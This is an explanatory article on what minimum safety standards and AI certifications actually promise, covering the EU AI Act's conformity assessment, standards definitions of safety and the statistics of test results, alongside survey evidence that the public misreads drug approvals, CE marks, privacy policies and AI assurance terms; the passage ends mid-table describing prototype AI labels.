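# How the public and other non-experts interpret minimum safety standards and certifications for AI systems

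## What does a minimum safety standard or certificate promise?

Safety standards and certificates are a common way to vouch for products that buyers cannot check themselves. Electrical goods, toys and medical devices have long had them, and lawmakers, standards bodies and testing companies are now extending them to artificial intelligence. A minimum safety standard states the lowest level of performance or protection allowed for a product, or required for it to claim conformity. A certificate is an outside body's written statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Both have a narrower meaning than the everyday word "safe". Whether the public notices the difference is an empirical question, and answering it starts with establishing what the people who write standards and issue certificates commit to.

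### From requirement to label

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and rejects those lacking a qualification the employer has asked for. Suppose also that an industry committee writes a standard for such tools, and one clause requires the tool to reject none of 1,000 test applications from qualified people. That clause limits only one kind of error, wrongly rejecting an applicant who has the qualification. The standard doesn't cover leaks of personal data, or how the tool treats applicants whose qualifications are in a foreign language, unless the committee wrote other clauses about them.

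Minimum standards for AI are only starting to appear. In *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS describes a voluntary minimum quality standard for low-risk AI systems that it is developing with auditors and testing companies.

Somebody must then show that the tool meets the requirement, a step called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), from staff at Germany's national accreditation body, follows EU law in defining it as demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Testing, inspection and certification are all forms of it, as the UK's national standards body, BSI, explains, and a first, second or third party can do the work. In the example, the software company is the first party, and it makes a self-declaration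 if it runs the 1,000 applications itself and publishes the result. An employer who runs them before buying is a second party. There is a certificate only when an independent third party does the checking and attests to the result.

"Assurance" is a looser term. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and counts developers and deployers among those who can provide it. An "assured" product may therefore have had no outside review.

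Accreditation is a formal finding that the checking body itself is competent, impartial and consistent, according to the definition that the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X reproduces in *Accreditation*. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. The bodies it monitors are mostly private firms paid by the makers. If an accredited laboratory certifies the hiring tool, the accreditor has vouched for the laboratory but has not assessed the tool.

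The last step is the label, a logo that the company puts on its website. The certificate lists a product, a version, a set of requirements and a date, which together make up its scope, but the logo shows none of these. A year later, an employer sees the logo and buys a newer version of the tool to sort applications in Polish, although the laboratory tested only English ones. The certificate is still accurate, but it applies only to the older version.

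The certificate alone also doesn't give that employer a legal claim if something goes wrong. According to ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which Gaia-X quotes in *Attestation*, a statement of conformity conveys assurance that the specified requirements have been demonstrated, but this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A separate contract or statute can attach legal consequences to a certificate.

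### What standards writers mean by "safe"

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a manual for committees that write safety standards, published by ISO and IEC, two worldwide federations of national standards bodies. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It then defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

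A product can therefore be safe in this sense and still hurt people. ISO/IEC state that every product includes hazards and so carries some residual risk. The definition excludes only risk above a certain level, which somebody has to set. ISO/IEC say this level can be based on, among other things, the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. They also ask committees to revisit the level when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. Cost is part of what "safe" means here, and a product that counted as safe ten years ago may not count as safe now, even if it hasn't changed.

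In the hiring example, the committee that chose 1,000 test applications was also deciding how many wrongful rejections society should accept in return for a cheaper test. ISO/IEC tell drafters to ask whom a standard will affect and what those people need from it. This is good practice, but it does not mean that the rejected applicants agreed to the trade-off.

In Clause 4 of the guide, ISO/IEC write that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which they call a misunderstanding. They use the word to mean protected from *recognised* hazards that are *likely* to cause harm. They advise drafters not to use "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where the words convey no useful extra information, because readers are likely to take them as an assurance of freedom from risk. For example, a "safety helmet" should be called a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" a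 "slip resistant" one. The replacements describe a function that buyers can understand and laboratories can test.

ISO/IEC cite no survey to support clause 4, and the guide's bibliography lists only other standards and guides. ISO's consumer policy committee helped to write the guide, so the claim is best taken as the working judgement of people with long experience of consumer products. It leaves open how common the misunderstanding is and why people read the word that way.

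The two qualifiers in the technical meaning matter more for AI than for helmets. Recognised hazards are those that somebody has thought of or that have already hurt someone. Helmet standards can draw on a long record of head injuries, while hiring tools have only a short record to learn from. However, ISO/IEC require drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a maker who knows that employers will use the tool for jobs it was not built for cannot rely on the instructions alone.

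### What the certificate is about

The term "certified AI" does not specify whether the certifier examined the organisation, how the organisation manages the risks of one product, or the product's measured behaviour.

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which it runs its AI work. According to a BSI webinar (2026), the standard's main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An auditor checks whether the company assesses AI risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate for particular products, so the maker of the hiring tool could hold the certificate whatever the tool's error rate, provided it manages its work as the standard requires. Management-system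 certificates are also the kind people are most likely to have come across. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, associates the word "certification" above all with management-system standards such as ISO 9001, for quality management.

BSI, which both publishes standards and sells certification, added three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each involves.

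The AI Risk Management Assessment examines how well a maker identifies and controls the risks of one product, model or module. It draws on a framework from the US standards institute NIST and on the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display the BSI Mark of Trust.

A second scheme tests the behaviour of applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The finished application is tested with the customer's own data, prompts and filters in place. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic content, and how good the summaries are. The customer receives an evaluation listing strengths and areas for improvement.

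In Biometric Update's account, the public mark comes from an assessment of how a company handles risk, while the scheme that measures what a product does leads to a report. A shopper who sees the mark could easily assume it means the product's performance was measured. BSI's own advertising does not make the distinction clearer. Its page for the *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* invites customers to "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", which is a much larger claim than the precise offer of "defined, measurable criteria" beneath it.

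The third scheme, a pilot, follows the procedure EU law sets for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. BSI is already accredited for this work, but only a "notified body", one designated by a national authority, may issue the certificates the law requires. Biometric Update reports that BSI was still working towards designation at the launch and that DEKRA, a competitor accredited by the Dutch authority, had not announced a designation either. Until BSI is designated, the service helps a company prepare for the legal assessment but does not replace it.

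Germany's TÜV companies, known there for car inspections, will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. It too has three separate certificates. One covers central quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For another, assessors review documents and visit the site to see how a provider limits the risks of a specific use. A buyer told that a product has "TÜV certification for AI" would need to ask which certificate it has.

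No international guidance on designing such schemes has been finished yet. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the planned guidance as a draft open for public comment until 3 November 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). Biometric Update suggests asking of any scheme what the assessor examines, against which requirements, who the assessor is, and what the certificate will count for. For software that changes every few weeks, another useful question is which version was assessed.

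### Who has to check under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to make conformity assessment of AI compulsory. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Only "high-risk" systems need a conformity assessment. A system can enter that category through its use, if the use appears in a list called Annex III, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product (or is itself such a product) whose own law calls for third-party assessment. Who does the assessing varies a good deal:

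| Type of system | Who assesses conformity | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed biometric systems, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems, where such standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
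| Other Annex III uses, including education, employment and law enforcement | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law for that product names | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems below the high-risk threshold | Nobody | No such duty |

The first three rows follow the European Commission's published text of *Article 43*. "Harmonised standards" are European standards, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

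The hiring tool falls in the third row. Its maker must carry out what the Act calls internal control. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, lists the work as internal checks and document reviews, verification against all the high-risk requirements, complete technical documentation, and quality management over the product's whole life. This work is substantial and required by law, but no outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. The maker then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, also found on plugs and toys, on its own responsibility. On this tool the marking would be a self-declaration, though it looks like an official stamp. A voluntary outside certificate would not change that. The testing company TÜV SÜD says in a release on PresseBox that its own AI certificate neither replaces the declaration nor entitles customers to the CE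 marking.

High-risk AI inside a regulated product does not always need an outside check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that where the law for a product lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a third party, adding high-risk AI does not remove that option. But the manufacturer must also apply standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues, writing before the amendment, criticised the Act's dependence on older product laws. They argue that it sorts AI systems by the risks those laws were written to address and gives too little weight to risks specific to AI.

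In the same regulation, lawmakers postponed most high-risk duties, which had been due on 2 August 2026, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) has since announced one of the missing standards, EN 18286, a quality-management standard written for the Act, and described it as providing a presumption of conformity. That presumption depends on the EU publishing a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. In a webinar the same month, BSI (2026) more cautiously called certification to the standard "one potential avenue".

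As of December 2026, a company can lawfully sell a hiring tool in the EU without an AI Act conformity assessment. If a type and model is on the market before the deadline of 2 December 2027, its provider may keep selling it unassessed until the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer comparing two similar products in 2028 could therefore find that only one has been assessed, even though both are sold legally.

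A certificate from a notified body is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, according to *Article 44* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, with extensions possible after re-assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment at any time. Changes in a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. How much a user can infer from a certificate in its third year therefore depends partly on how broadly the provider described those changes.

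### What a clean test result shows

Even within its scope, a passed test supports a weaker conclusion than most people would guess, and the arithmetic is short. Say the hiring tool met its requirement: 1,000 applications from qualified people, no wrongful rejections. Let *p* be the true probability that the tool rejects a qualified applicant. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. By the usual convention, the largest failure rate still compatible with the clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

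(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the tool fails in at most about 0.3% of cases. It could still wrongly reject up to about 3,000 of every million applications from qualified people.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, not an estimate, because the test cannot distinguish a true rate of 0.3% from a rate of zero. If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To support a limit of one failure in 100,000, the laboratory would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is one reason minimum standards for rare failures are expensive to verify.

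All this assumes conditions that a certificate may not mention. The trials must be independent. If the laboratory produced its 1,000 applications by changing the names on ten templates, it may have learned little more than it would from ten trials, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The number of attempts also matters. A tool that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing on any one batch. If its maker can keep trying fresh batches until it passes, it has about a 64% chance of passing within twenty attempts, and its certificate would look the same as one earned on the first attempt.

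A count of failures also leaves out severity, which is half of ISO/IEC's definition of risk. A wrongful rejection that a recruiter catches the next morning counts the same as one that ends somebody's career. ISO/IEC also warn drafters that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk. The calculation shows one way this can happen, since a product that fails once in ten thousand uses would usually get through a thousand without a failure.

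The hardest condition to verify is that the trials resemble real use. If the test applications were typed, in English and from recent graduates, the 0.3% limit applies only to similar applications, not to scanned forms, foreign diplomas or people returning to work after ten years. A careful tester of a hiring tool can at least list the kinds of application that employers receive and sample from each, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, because people use it for tasks that nobody fixed in advance.

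## Do people read official approval as a guarantee in other fields?

An employer who sees a badge on the hiring tool's website may overestimate how well the tool had to perform, or think the laboratory tested uses it never looked at. She may also think an outsider did a check that the maker did itself, or that someone did a check when nobody did. Few people have had to interpret an AI certificate yet. But Americans have lived with approved drugs for decades, Europeans with the CE mark, and internet users with privacy policies, and researchers have asked some of them what they think these mean.

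### How good an approved drug has to be

US law requires a drug maker to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug has the effect claimed for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then weighs that effect against the harms. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, quotes the agency as saying that an approved drug's benefits "outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended population".

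A drug that helps one patient in ten can pass that test if its harms are small enough, and a cancer drug can pass despite severe side effects. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty in US Cancer Drug Approvals* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA approved 42 uses of 24 breast cancer drugs over two decades. Patients lived longer in 41% of those uses, by a median of 2.8 months, and had a better quality of life in 14%. Eight of the 42 uses were approved through a faster route, in which the agency accepts an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Two of those eight approvals later ended because a benefit had not been confirmed.

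Trials can also miss rare harms. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect one user in 1,000, by the 3/*n* rule. CBS News' *Puzzling pills* gives the example of Vioxx, an approved arthritis drug that Merck withdrew after its heart risks became known.

The *Puzzling pills* story covered a 2009 survey of nearly 3,000 US adults by Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues. According to PharmaTimes' *Many US adults believe FDA approves "very effective, safe" drugs only* (2011), 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The figures were similar in a 2014 survey, at 44% and 22%.

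In 2017, FDA researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,744 adults. Most (86%) knew that the agency approves prescription drugs. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that more than half knew an approved drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but only 25.1% knew that it will not necessarily help most of the people who take it. It also reports that 17.5% thought an approved drug would cure the condition, and 42.9% did not know that approved drugs may cause harm.

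The rate of misreading in these figures depends on how strong a belief the researchers asked about. Fewer than one in five people expected a cure. About a quarter in the earlier surveys thought approved drugs had no serious side effects, and around 40% thought a drug had to be extremely effective to be approved. Three quarters did not recognize that a drug can be approved without helping most users, although that figure presumably includes people who said they didn't know. So a minority take approval as a literal guarantee, but a majority probably expect more than the FDA requires.

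Knowing the rule for drug approval doesn't seem to be enough to understand what approval implies. More than half of the 2017 sample knew that benefits must outweigh risks, but only a quarter knew that a drug need not help most users, so at least a quarter knew the rule and missed this consequence of it. Even professionals show this pattern. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards and the Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, 91% of the US pharmacists who answered knew the rule, but only 58% knew that approval does not mean a drug has proved as effective as others already approved. These percentages are rough because fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists invited took part.

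People show a slightly better understanding of approval when asked open questions than when given multiple choice. When Forrest and colleagues interviewed 30 US breast cancer patients in early 2025, many correctly said that approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or used the official phrase "safe and effective". Others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or beats the standard treatment. One patient with metastatic cancer said the only sure thing was that she would never be cured. The general public would probably do worse, because these patients had a strong reason to learn about drugs and 19 of the 30 had a college or graduate degree.

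### What the approval covers

A person can understand the FDA's test and still assume the agency has applied it to things it never tested, such as advertisements. The FDA does not generally approve prescription drug advertisements aimed at the US public before they run. The FDA's *Completed Research Projects* reports that 31% of the 2017 sample thought it did and about half didn't know, which leaves roughly a fifth with the correct answer. Between 22% and 41% thought the FDA approved particular components of the advertisements.

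More people were wrong about medicines sold without a prescription. Brennan reports that 69.3% thought the FDA approves all of them. But companies sell many under general rules for their active ingredients, without separate approval for each product. The mistake is reasonable, since packets with and without separate approval look much alike and sit in the same pharmacy.

People make a similar mistake about the scope of health privacy law. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, but many people assume that it protects health data wherever the data go. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) asked 2,014 US adults whether the law prevents apps that provide health information, such as exercise and fertility apps, from selling users' data to marketers. Only 18% knew that it doesn't, while 37% believed that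 it does and 45% said they didn't know. Someone who believes that it does may enter her cycle dates into a fertility app thinking that the law prevents their sale.

### Who did the checking

An outside authority approves drugs, but the CE mark is often only the maker's own declaration, as it would be on the hiring tool. EU law requires an outside body to assess some riskier products, but shoppers see the same two letters on both kinds of product.

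In *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017), the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that people who buy a toy car or bicycle helmet with the CE mark cannot assume it is safe, and that the mark is not a quality label. It found that, on average, about 800 products covered by the system have to come off the European market each year because they are unsafe or unhealthy. Without the number of products on sale, that figure can't show how likely any one of them is to be dangerous, but it does show that the mark alone doesn't keep dangerous products out.

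There is much less evidence on what shoppers believe about the CE mark than on what people believe about drug approval. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, reported that 92% of participants in a survey knew that the letters stand for "Conformité Européenne". Knowing this matters little, because a parent can know the phrase and still think that a government laboratory tested a toy. It is easy to mistake the manufacturer's own declaration for an outside check, but the NSAI figure doesn't show how many people do.

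Official advice makes this error easier to make. In a warning to manufacturers, the British trading standards institute called the mark "a reassuring symbol" which indicates that goods "have been tested to high standards" (CTSI, 2018). It did not mention that the manufacturer may have done the testing. NSAI's chief executive did say that there is "never a 100% guarantee" that a marked product is safe, but he attributed this to counterfeiting and misuse of the mark. A reader could easily conclude that a genuine mark is a guarantee, although even a fully compliant product still carries some risk.

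### Whether anybody checked at all

People also assume that a product has been checked because it is on sale. *What do people need to know about endocrine disrupting chemicals and health?* describes an earlier study of 135 women aged 49 to 56, in which 76% wrongly thought that chemicals in the US undergo safety testing before companies use them in products, even though 92% knew that babies in the womb can be exposed to harmful chemicals. The sample was small and narrow.

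Answers were less one-sided for dietary supplements, which the FDA does not approve before sale. Brennan reports that 24.9% of the 2017 sample thought the agency approves them and 24.5% were unsure, so about half answered correctly. A more recent survey of 1,024 online pharmacy users, reported by KQ2, a US local news outlet, found that 59% believed supplements were FDA-tested or approved. An online pharmacy commissioned that survey, and the respondents were not a cross-section of the country, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the public has become more confused.

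The phrase "privacy policy" sounds like a promise of privacy, even though it involves neither an approval nor a minimum standard. A privacy policy is a legal document in which a company describes what it does with personal data. A company that sells its customers' data can say so in the policy, and many do.

In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) collected six US surveys from 2003 to 2015 on what people think a privacy policy guarantees. The wording varied, but in each survey a majority of those who gave a definite answer got it wrong, from 54% to 73%. The lowest figure came from a 2014 poll, which used the strictest statement. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don't know what a privacy policy is* reports that 52% of internet users in that poll agreed that a privacy policy "ensures that the company keeps confidential all the information it collects",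 44% correctly disagreed, and 3% skipped the question.

Surveys in 2009, 2012 and 2015, and the 2022 survey behind *Americans Can't Consent*, used almost the same statement, that a site with a privacy policy will not share a visitor's information with other companies without permission. The published percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2018 paper leaves out people who were unsure, while the 2023 report counts them as wrong, which gives 56%. The table shows shares of all respondents, which makes the first three rows approximate.

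| Survey year | People asked | Wrong | Right | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,000 | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| 2012 | 1,503 | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| 2015 | 1,506 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2022 | 2,014 | 33% | 44% | 23% |

By this measure, the share who answered correctly doubled in 13 years, and in 2022 more people were right than wrong. Part of the fall in wrong answers may come from a change in method, because the earlier surveys were by telephone, while 95% of the 2022 respondents answered online, where it may be easier to admit to not knowing. The change in method would not readily explain why correct answers rose in every survey. The public seems to have learned something, though slowly, and well over half still could not give the right answer in 2022.

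Turow and colleagues found that women, people with less education and people with household incomes below $100,000 were more likely to be wrong. These differences stayed about the same size from 2009 to 2015 as everyone improved. Age made no significant difference.

The 2022 survey also helps separate false belief from ignorance. Respondents answered 17 true-or-false questions about online data, and 77% got nine or fewer right. On most questions, people who didn't know the answer mostly said so, but the privacy policy statement was one of only two on which mistaken answers outnumbered "don't know". Only 43% knew that all fifty states require companies to notify people of data breaches, so the public doesn't simply overestimate protection everywhere. The label "privacy policy" seems to give people a wrong idea that they would not otherwise have.

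### What carries over to AI

The error about who did the checking should carry over most directly, because the CE mark will also appear on AI products that only their makers have assessed. An employer who thinks the mark on a toaster means that an outside laboratory tested it has no reason to read it differently on software. People also seem likely to misunderstand what a certificate covers. If they assume that a drug's approval covers advertisements the FDA never approved, they may well assume that a certificate for a company's management system covers the accuracy of its product.

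*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 982 US adults, who were asked to imagine that they had diabetes and that their doctor used an AI tool to look for eye damage in their scans. Of these, 67% said it was "fairly" or "very" true that FDA approval of the tool was important to them. People who were comfortable with the tool cared more about approval, though the researchers had expected them to care less. The researchers suggest that people may be using approval as a proxy for the tool's safety and effectiveness.

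That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The researchers asked how much approval matters, not what it means, and someone who understood the FDA's test perfectly could also want a tool to pass it. Answers also varied by group. The odds of rating approval important were about half as high among Black respondents as among white respondents, and the odds for Republicans relative to Democrats were lower still. The question was about a tool the FDA "has approved", but the route the researchers describe is *clearance*, which generally requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A respondent who imagined something like a drug trial would have had the wrong procedure in mind.

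The percentages should not be applied to AI. Nearly all of them are American, and the drug figures concern a single public agency, the FDA, that people have known all their lives. Some people trust it because it is familiar, without knowing much about it. A participant in *Women's Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products* said, "Do I know what the FDA is? No. But I trust it". Others in the same study distrusted the agency because of its perceived ties to drug companies. A new AI mark from a private certifier starts without that history. People might trust it less than the FDA, or they might mistake it for a government approval because they have nothing else to compare it with.

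Drugs also differ from AI in ways that affect how much harm a misreading does. An approved pill's composition stays the same from year to year, whereas an AI product may change within weeks of its assessment. Patients also get prescription drugs through a doctor, while someone who picks a certified chatbot from an app store usually chooses alone. The patients whom Forrest and colleagues interviewed coped with uncertainty largely by relying on their oncologists, who could switch them to another treatment if the first one failed.

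## What do people think it means for an AI system to be certified?

The surveys about drugs and privacy policies compared people's beliefs with a correct answer. Researchers who study AI certification have mostly asked whether people like the idea, whom they would trust to certify systems, and how the vocabulary sounds to them. People may like certificates because they misunderstand them, so favourable answers don't show how people interpret them. Some of these studies still contain evidence of misunderstanding, often in details that the researchers discussed only briefly.

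### Seventeen terms for checking AI

The most detailed evidence comes from focus groups that Thinks Insight & Strategy ran for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wanted to learn how to talk to the public about AI assurance (*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance*, 2024). The agency recruited 35 people of varied age, class, ethnicity and confidence with technology, and split them into six online groups. Each group met twice for 90 minutes, a week apart. In the first session, participants discussed AI, why they trusted other products, and a set of assurance terms. In the second, the moderators related the terms to four uses of AI: self-driving cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning in schools, and unlocking phones with face recognition.

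None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance", so they worked out what it meant from things they knew, such as car safety tests, Ofsted's school inspections and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. They assumed that somebody would inspect AI products too, but didn't specify who would do it or what the inspectors would check.

The ratings below are the agency's own judgement of the discussions. Most measure how reassured people felt, and three measure how well they understood the term.

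| Term | Rating | How people took it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Practical protection, like seat belts and airbags |
| Validation | High | An official and independent check |
| Risk assessment | High | Familiar from work, and aimed at real dangers |
| Legally compliant | High | The law will back people up if things go wrong |
| Performance testing | Medium | Makers improving a product for their own benefit |
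| Impact assessment | Medium | Whether the AI works, probably judged by its maker |
| Audit | Medium | Thorough and regular, but with no sign of who does it |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon |
| Compliance audit | Low | Vague and technical |
| Conformity assessment | Low | Jargon, with no clue what the AI conforms to |
| Bias, bias audit, discrimination | Low | Hard to see how anyone could test AI for this |
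| Certified | High (understanding) | An official body checked and approved it |
| Certification scheme | High (understanding) | The checks needed to become certified |
| Accreditation | Medium (understanding) | Much the same as "certified", or jargon |
| Trusted third party | Low | Could be an independent body or a business |

How reassuring a term sounds has little to do with how strict the check is. In software engineering, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This is about as strict as a check can be, yet the term ranked near the bottom for reassurance. "Validation" did well partly because the explanation shown with it mentioned an independent check. One woman responded to "conformity assessment", the term for the whole process in EU law, by asking what the rules were.

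People often understood more than the ratings suggest. They pointed out that a performance test doesn't show that a product is safe, because better performance might only mean that the AI is faster or more powerful. Some asked what the threshold for "safe" was. The agency attributed this question to anxiety about driverless cars, but under ISO and IEC's definition of safety, each standards committee has to answer it too.

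Participants also misunderstood some terms, in some cases by assuming outside oversight that wasn't there. When moderators used "governance" for a company's internal controls, participants often took it to mean legislation. They made a similar mistake with "certified", one of the two best-understood terms. They said it meant that an official body had checked the system against certain criteria and approved it, and the agency counted this as understanding the term. They were right about the criteria, but most certifiers are private firms. To show how well people understood "certification scheme", the agency quotes a man who pictured "a group that would certify themselves together", which is closer to self-declaration.

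A high rating seems to mean that participants recognized the word and thought it implied some kind of check. The moderators apparently didn't ask what a certificate doesn't cover, so we can't tell from the groups how many participants would have assumed that one covers every use or every later version of a product.

### When people want to know more

For most participants, hearing that an AI product was certified was enough to build trust. They compared certification to the FCA's mark on financial products and the British Lion stamp on eggs. They knew that the FCA regulates firms but not how it evaluates them, and they weren't very interested in finding out. Certification appealed to them partly because it saved them from doing their own research.

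Thinks Insight & Strategy concluded that the public generally neither wants nor needs detailed information, and advised the assurance industry to promote who did the checking rather than what they checked. That is reasonable advice for winning trust, but it would not have helped the employer who bought an untested version of the hiring tool to sort applications in Polish, because she could have known which laboratory issued the certificate and still made the same mistake.

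Such a shortcut can mislead people. Participants listed the browser padlock among the signs that someone has checked and approved a product or service, and that it is therefore safe. But the padlock shows only that the connection to a site is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too.

For some products, people didn't look for a certificate. They assumed that companies had already tested the face recognition on their phones, because well-known brands such as Apple sell it to everybody. The agency notes that people asked for detail only after long discussion, and that they already used products like Alexa without it. Their assumption about phones resembles the belief that chemicals on sale must have passed a safety test. The assumption may often be correct for a large company's phone, but the duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a system's risk category, not its popularity.

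Self-driving cars drew the opposite reaction. Many of the less digitally confident participants would not trust even a certified one, and the confident participants also had doubts. One man imagined a glitch on the motorway. Others said they would consider a driverless car only after extensive public use had proved it safe. These participants did not see a certificate as a guarantee of safety. Waiting makes sense because millions of journeys can reveal failures too rare to show up in laboratory trials, but other passengers bear the risk in the meantime.

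What an AI system is used for affects how much weight people give its certificate. People seem most likely to assume a certificate covers more than it does when the product doesn't feel dangerous, but such a product can still do harm. Most participants struggled to see how software could treat people unfairly, for example in job applications. An employer who also doesn't see this risk would have no reason to ask whether a hiring tool's certificate covers foreign qualifications.

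Some people objected to AI for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. Those who disliked the idea of AI replacing a doctor or a teacher were less reassured by assurance from the start. Some also didn't trust teachers with a certified product, because they thought teachers had too little time to check it properly themselves. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) covers a later UK survey in which 52% wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI into public services, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts. Certification can't meet that demand, because it only concerns whether a system meets its requirements.

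### Experts and lay users compared

Sarah Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users for a paper at CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with technology. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where some of the team work, says the study examines how both groups interpret AI certification and what they expect from it. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, an AI vendor's summary of the paper, lay users were more favourable and took certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system. Experts were more sceptical and said that whether certification justified trust depended on how rigorous the process was.

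Interviews on this scale are good for finding out which views exist and what reasons people give for them. If one in ten people held a belief, a random sample of 15 would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one of them. A random sample of 35, the number of people in the UK groups, would have about a 97% chance.

Interviews and focus groups are bad at measuring how common a view is or how much two groups differ. For example, a study might find that ten of 15 lay users and six of 15 experts praised certification. Even if experts and lay users in general held identical views, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time. People who volunteer for an interview about AI are also not a random sample, and people in focus groups hear each other's answers before giving their own.

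The 15 interviews found that lay people welcome certification, and the similar reactions of the earlier UK groups strengthen that finding. However, Scharowski et al. (2023) concluded from interviews with end-users, in the earlier study *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection but that worries about how well a model performs are harder to address. Lay people therefore don't welcome certification equally for everything it might cover.

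Experts and lay users in the 2026 study both wanted checks to continue after certification. Experts wanted a new check when the system is updated, while lay users preferred an annual review. An annual review works well for cars and boilers, which change mainly through wear, but it would cover only one in twelve versions of a hiring tool that is updated every month. The AI Act is closer to the experts' view because it requires reassessment after substantial modifications.

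The groups also differed on how to stop companies from faking certificates. Lay users wanted strict laws and penalties, including making forgery a criminal offence. Experts mentioned penalties too but concentrated on technical safeguards, such as digital labels and cryptographic methods. A cryptographic signature could let buyers confirm that a mark is genuine before they buy, whereas prosecution comes after someone has been deceived, but neither would help buyers who misunderstand what a genuine mark means.

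### A label that people liked and misread

The clearest evidence that people can like a label and misread it comes from practitioners, most of whom knew a good deal about AI. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people who worked with AI or were interested in it. By their own assessment, three were experts, eight were engineers with some experience of building models, four used AI services and one was a beginner. The researchers showed them prototype labels, modelled on the EU's energy labels, for two programs that recognise what is in a picture. Each label had an overall letter grade and four colour-coded measurements:

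| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Pictures identified correctly | 63% | 81% |
| Correct on corrupted pictures ("robustness") | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per picture | 0.6 watt-seconds | 1.6 watt-seconds |
| Running time | 1.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

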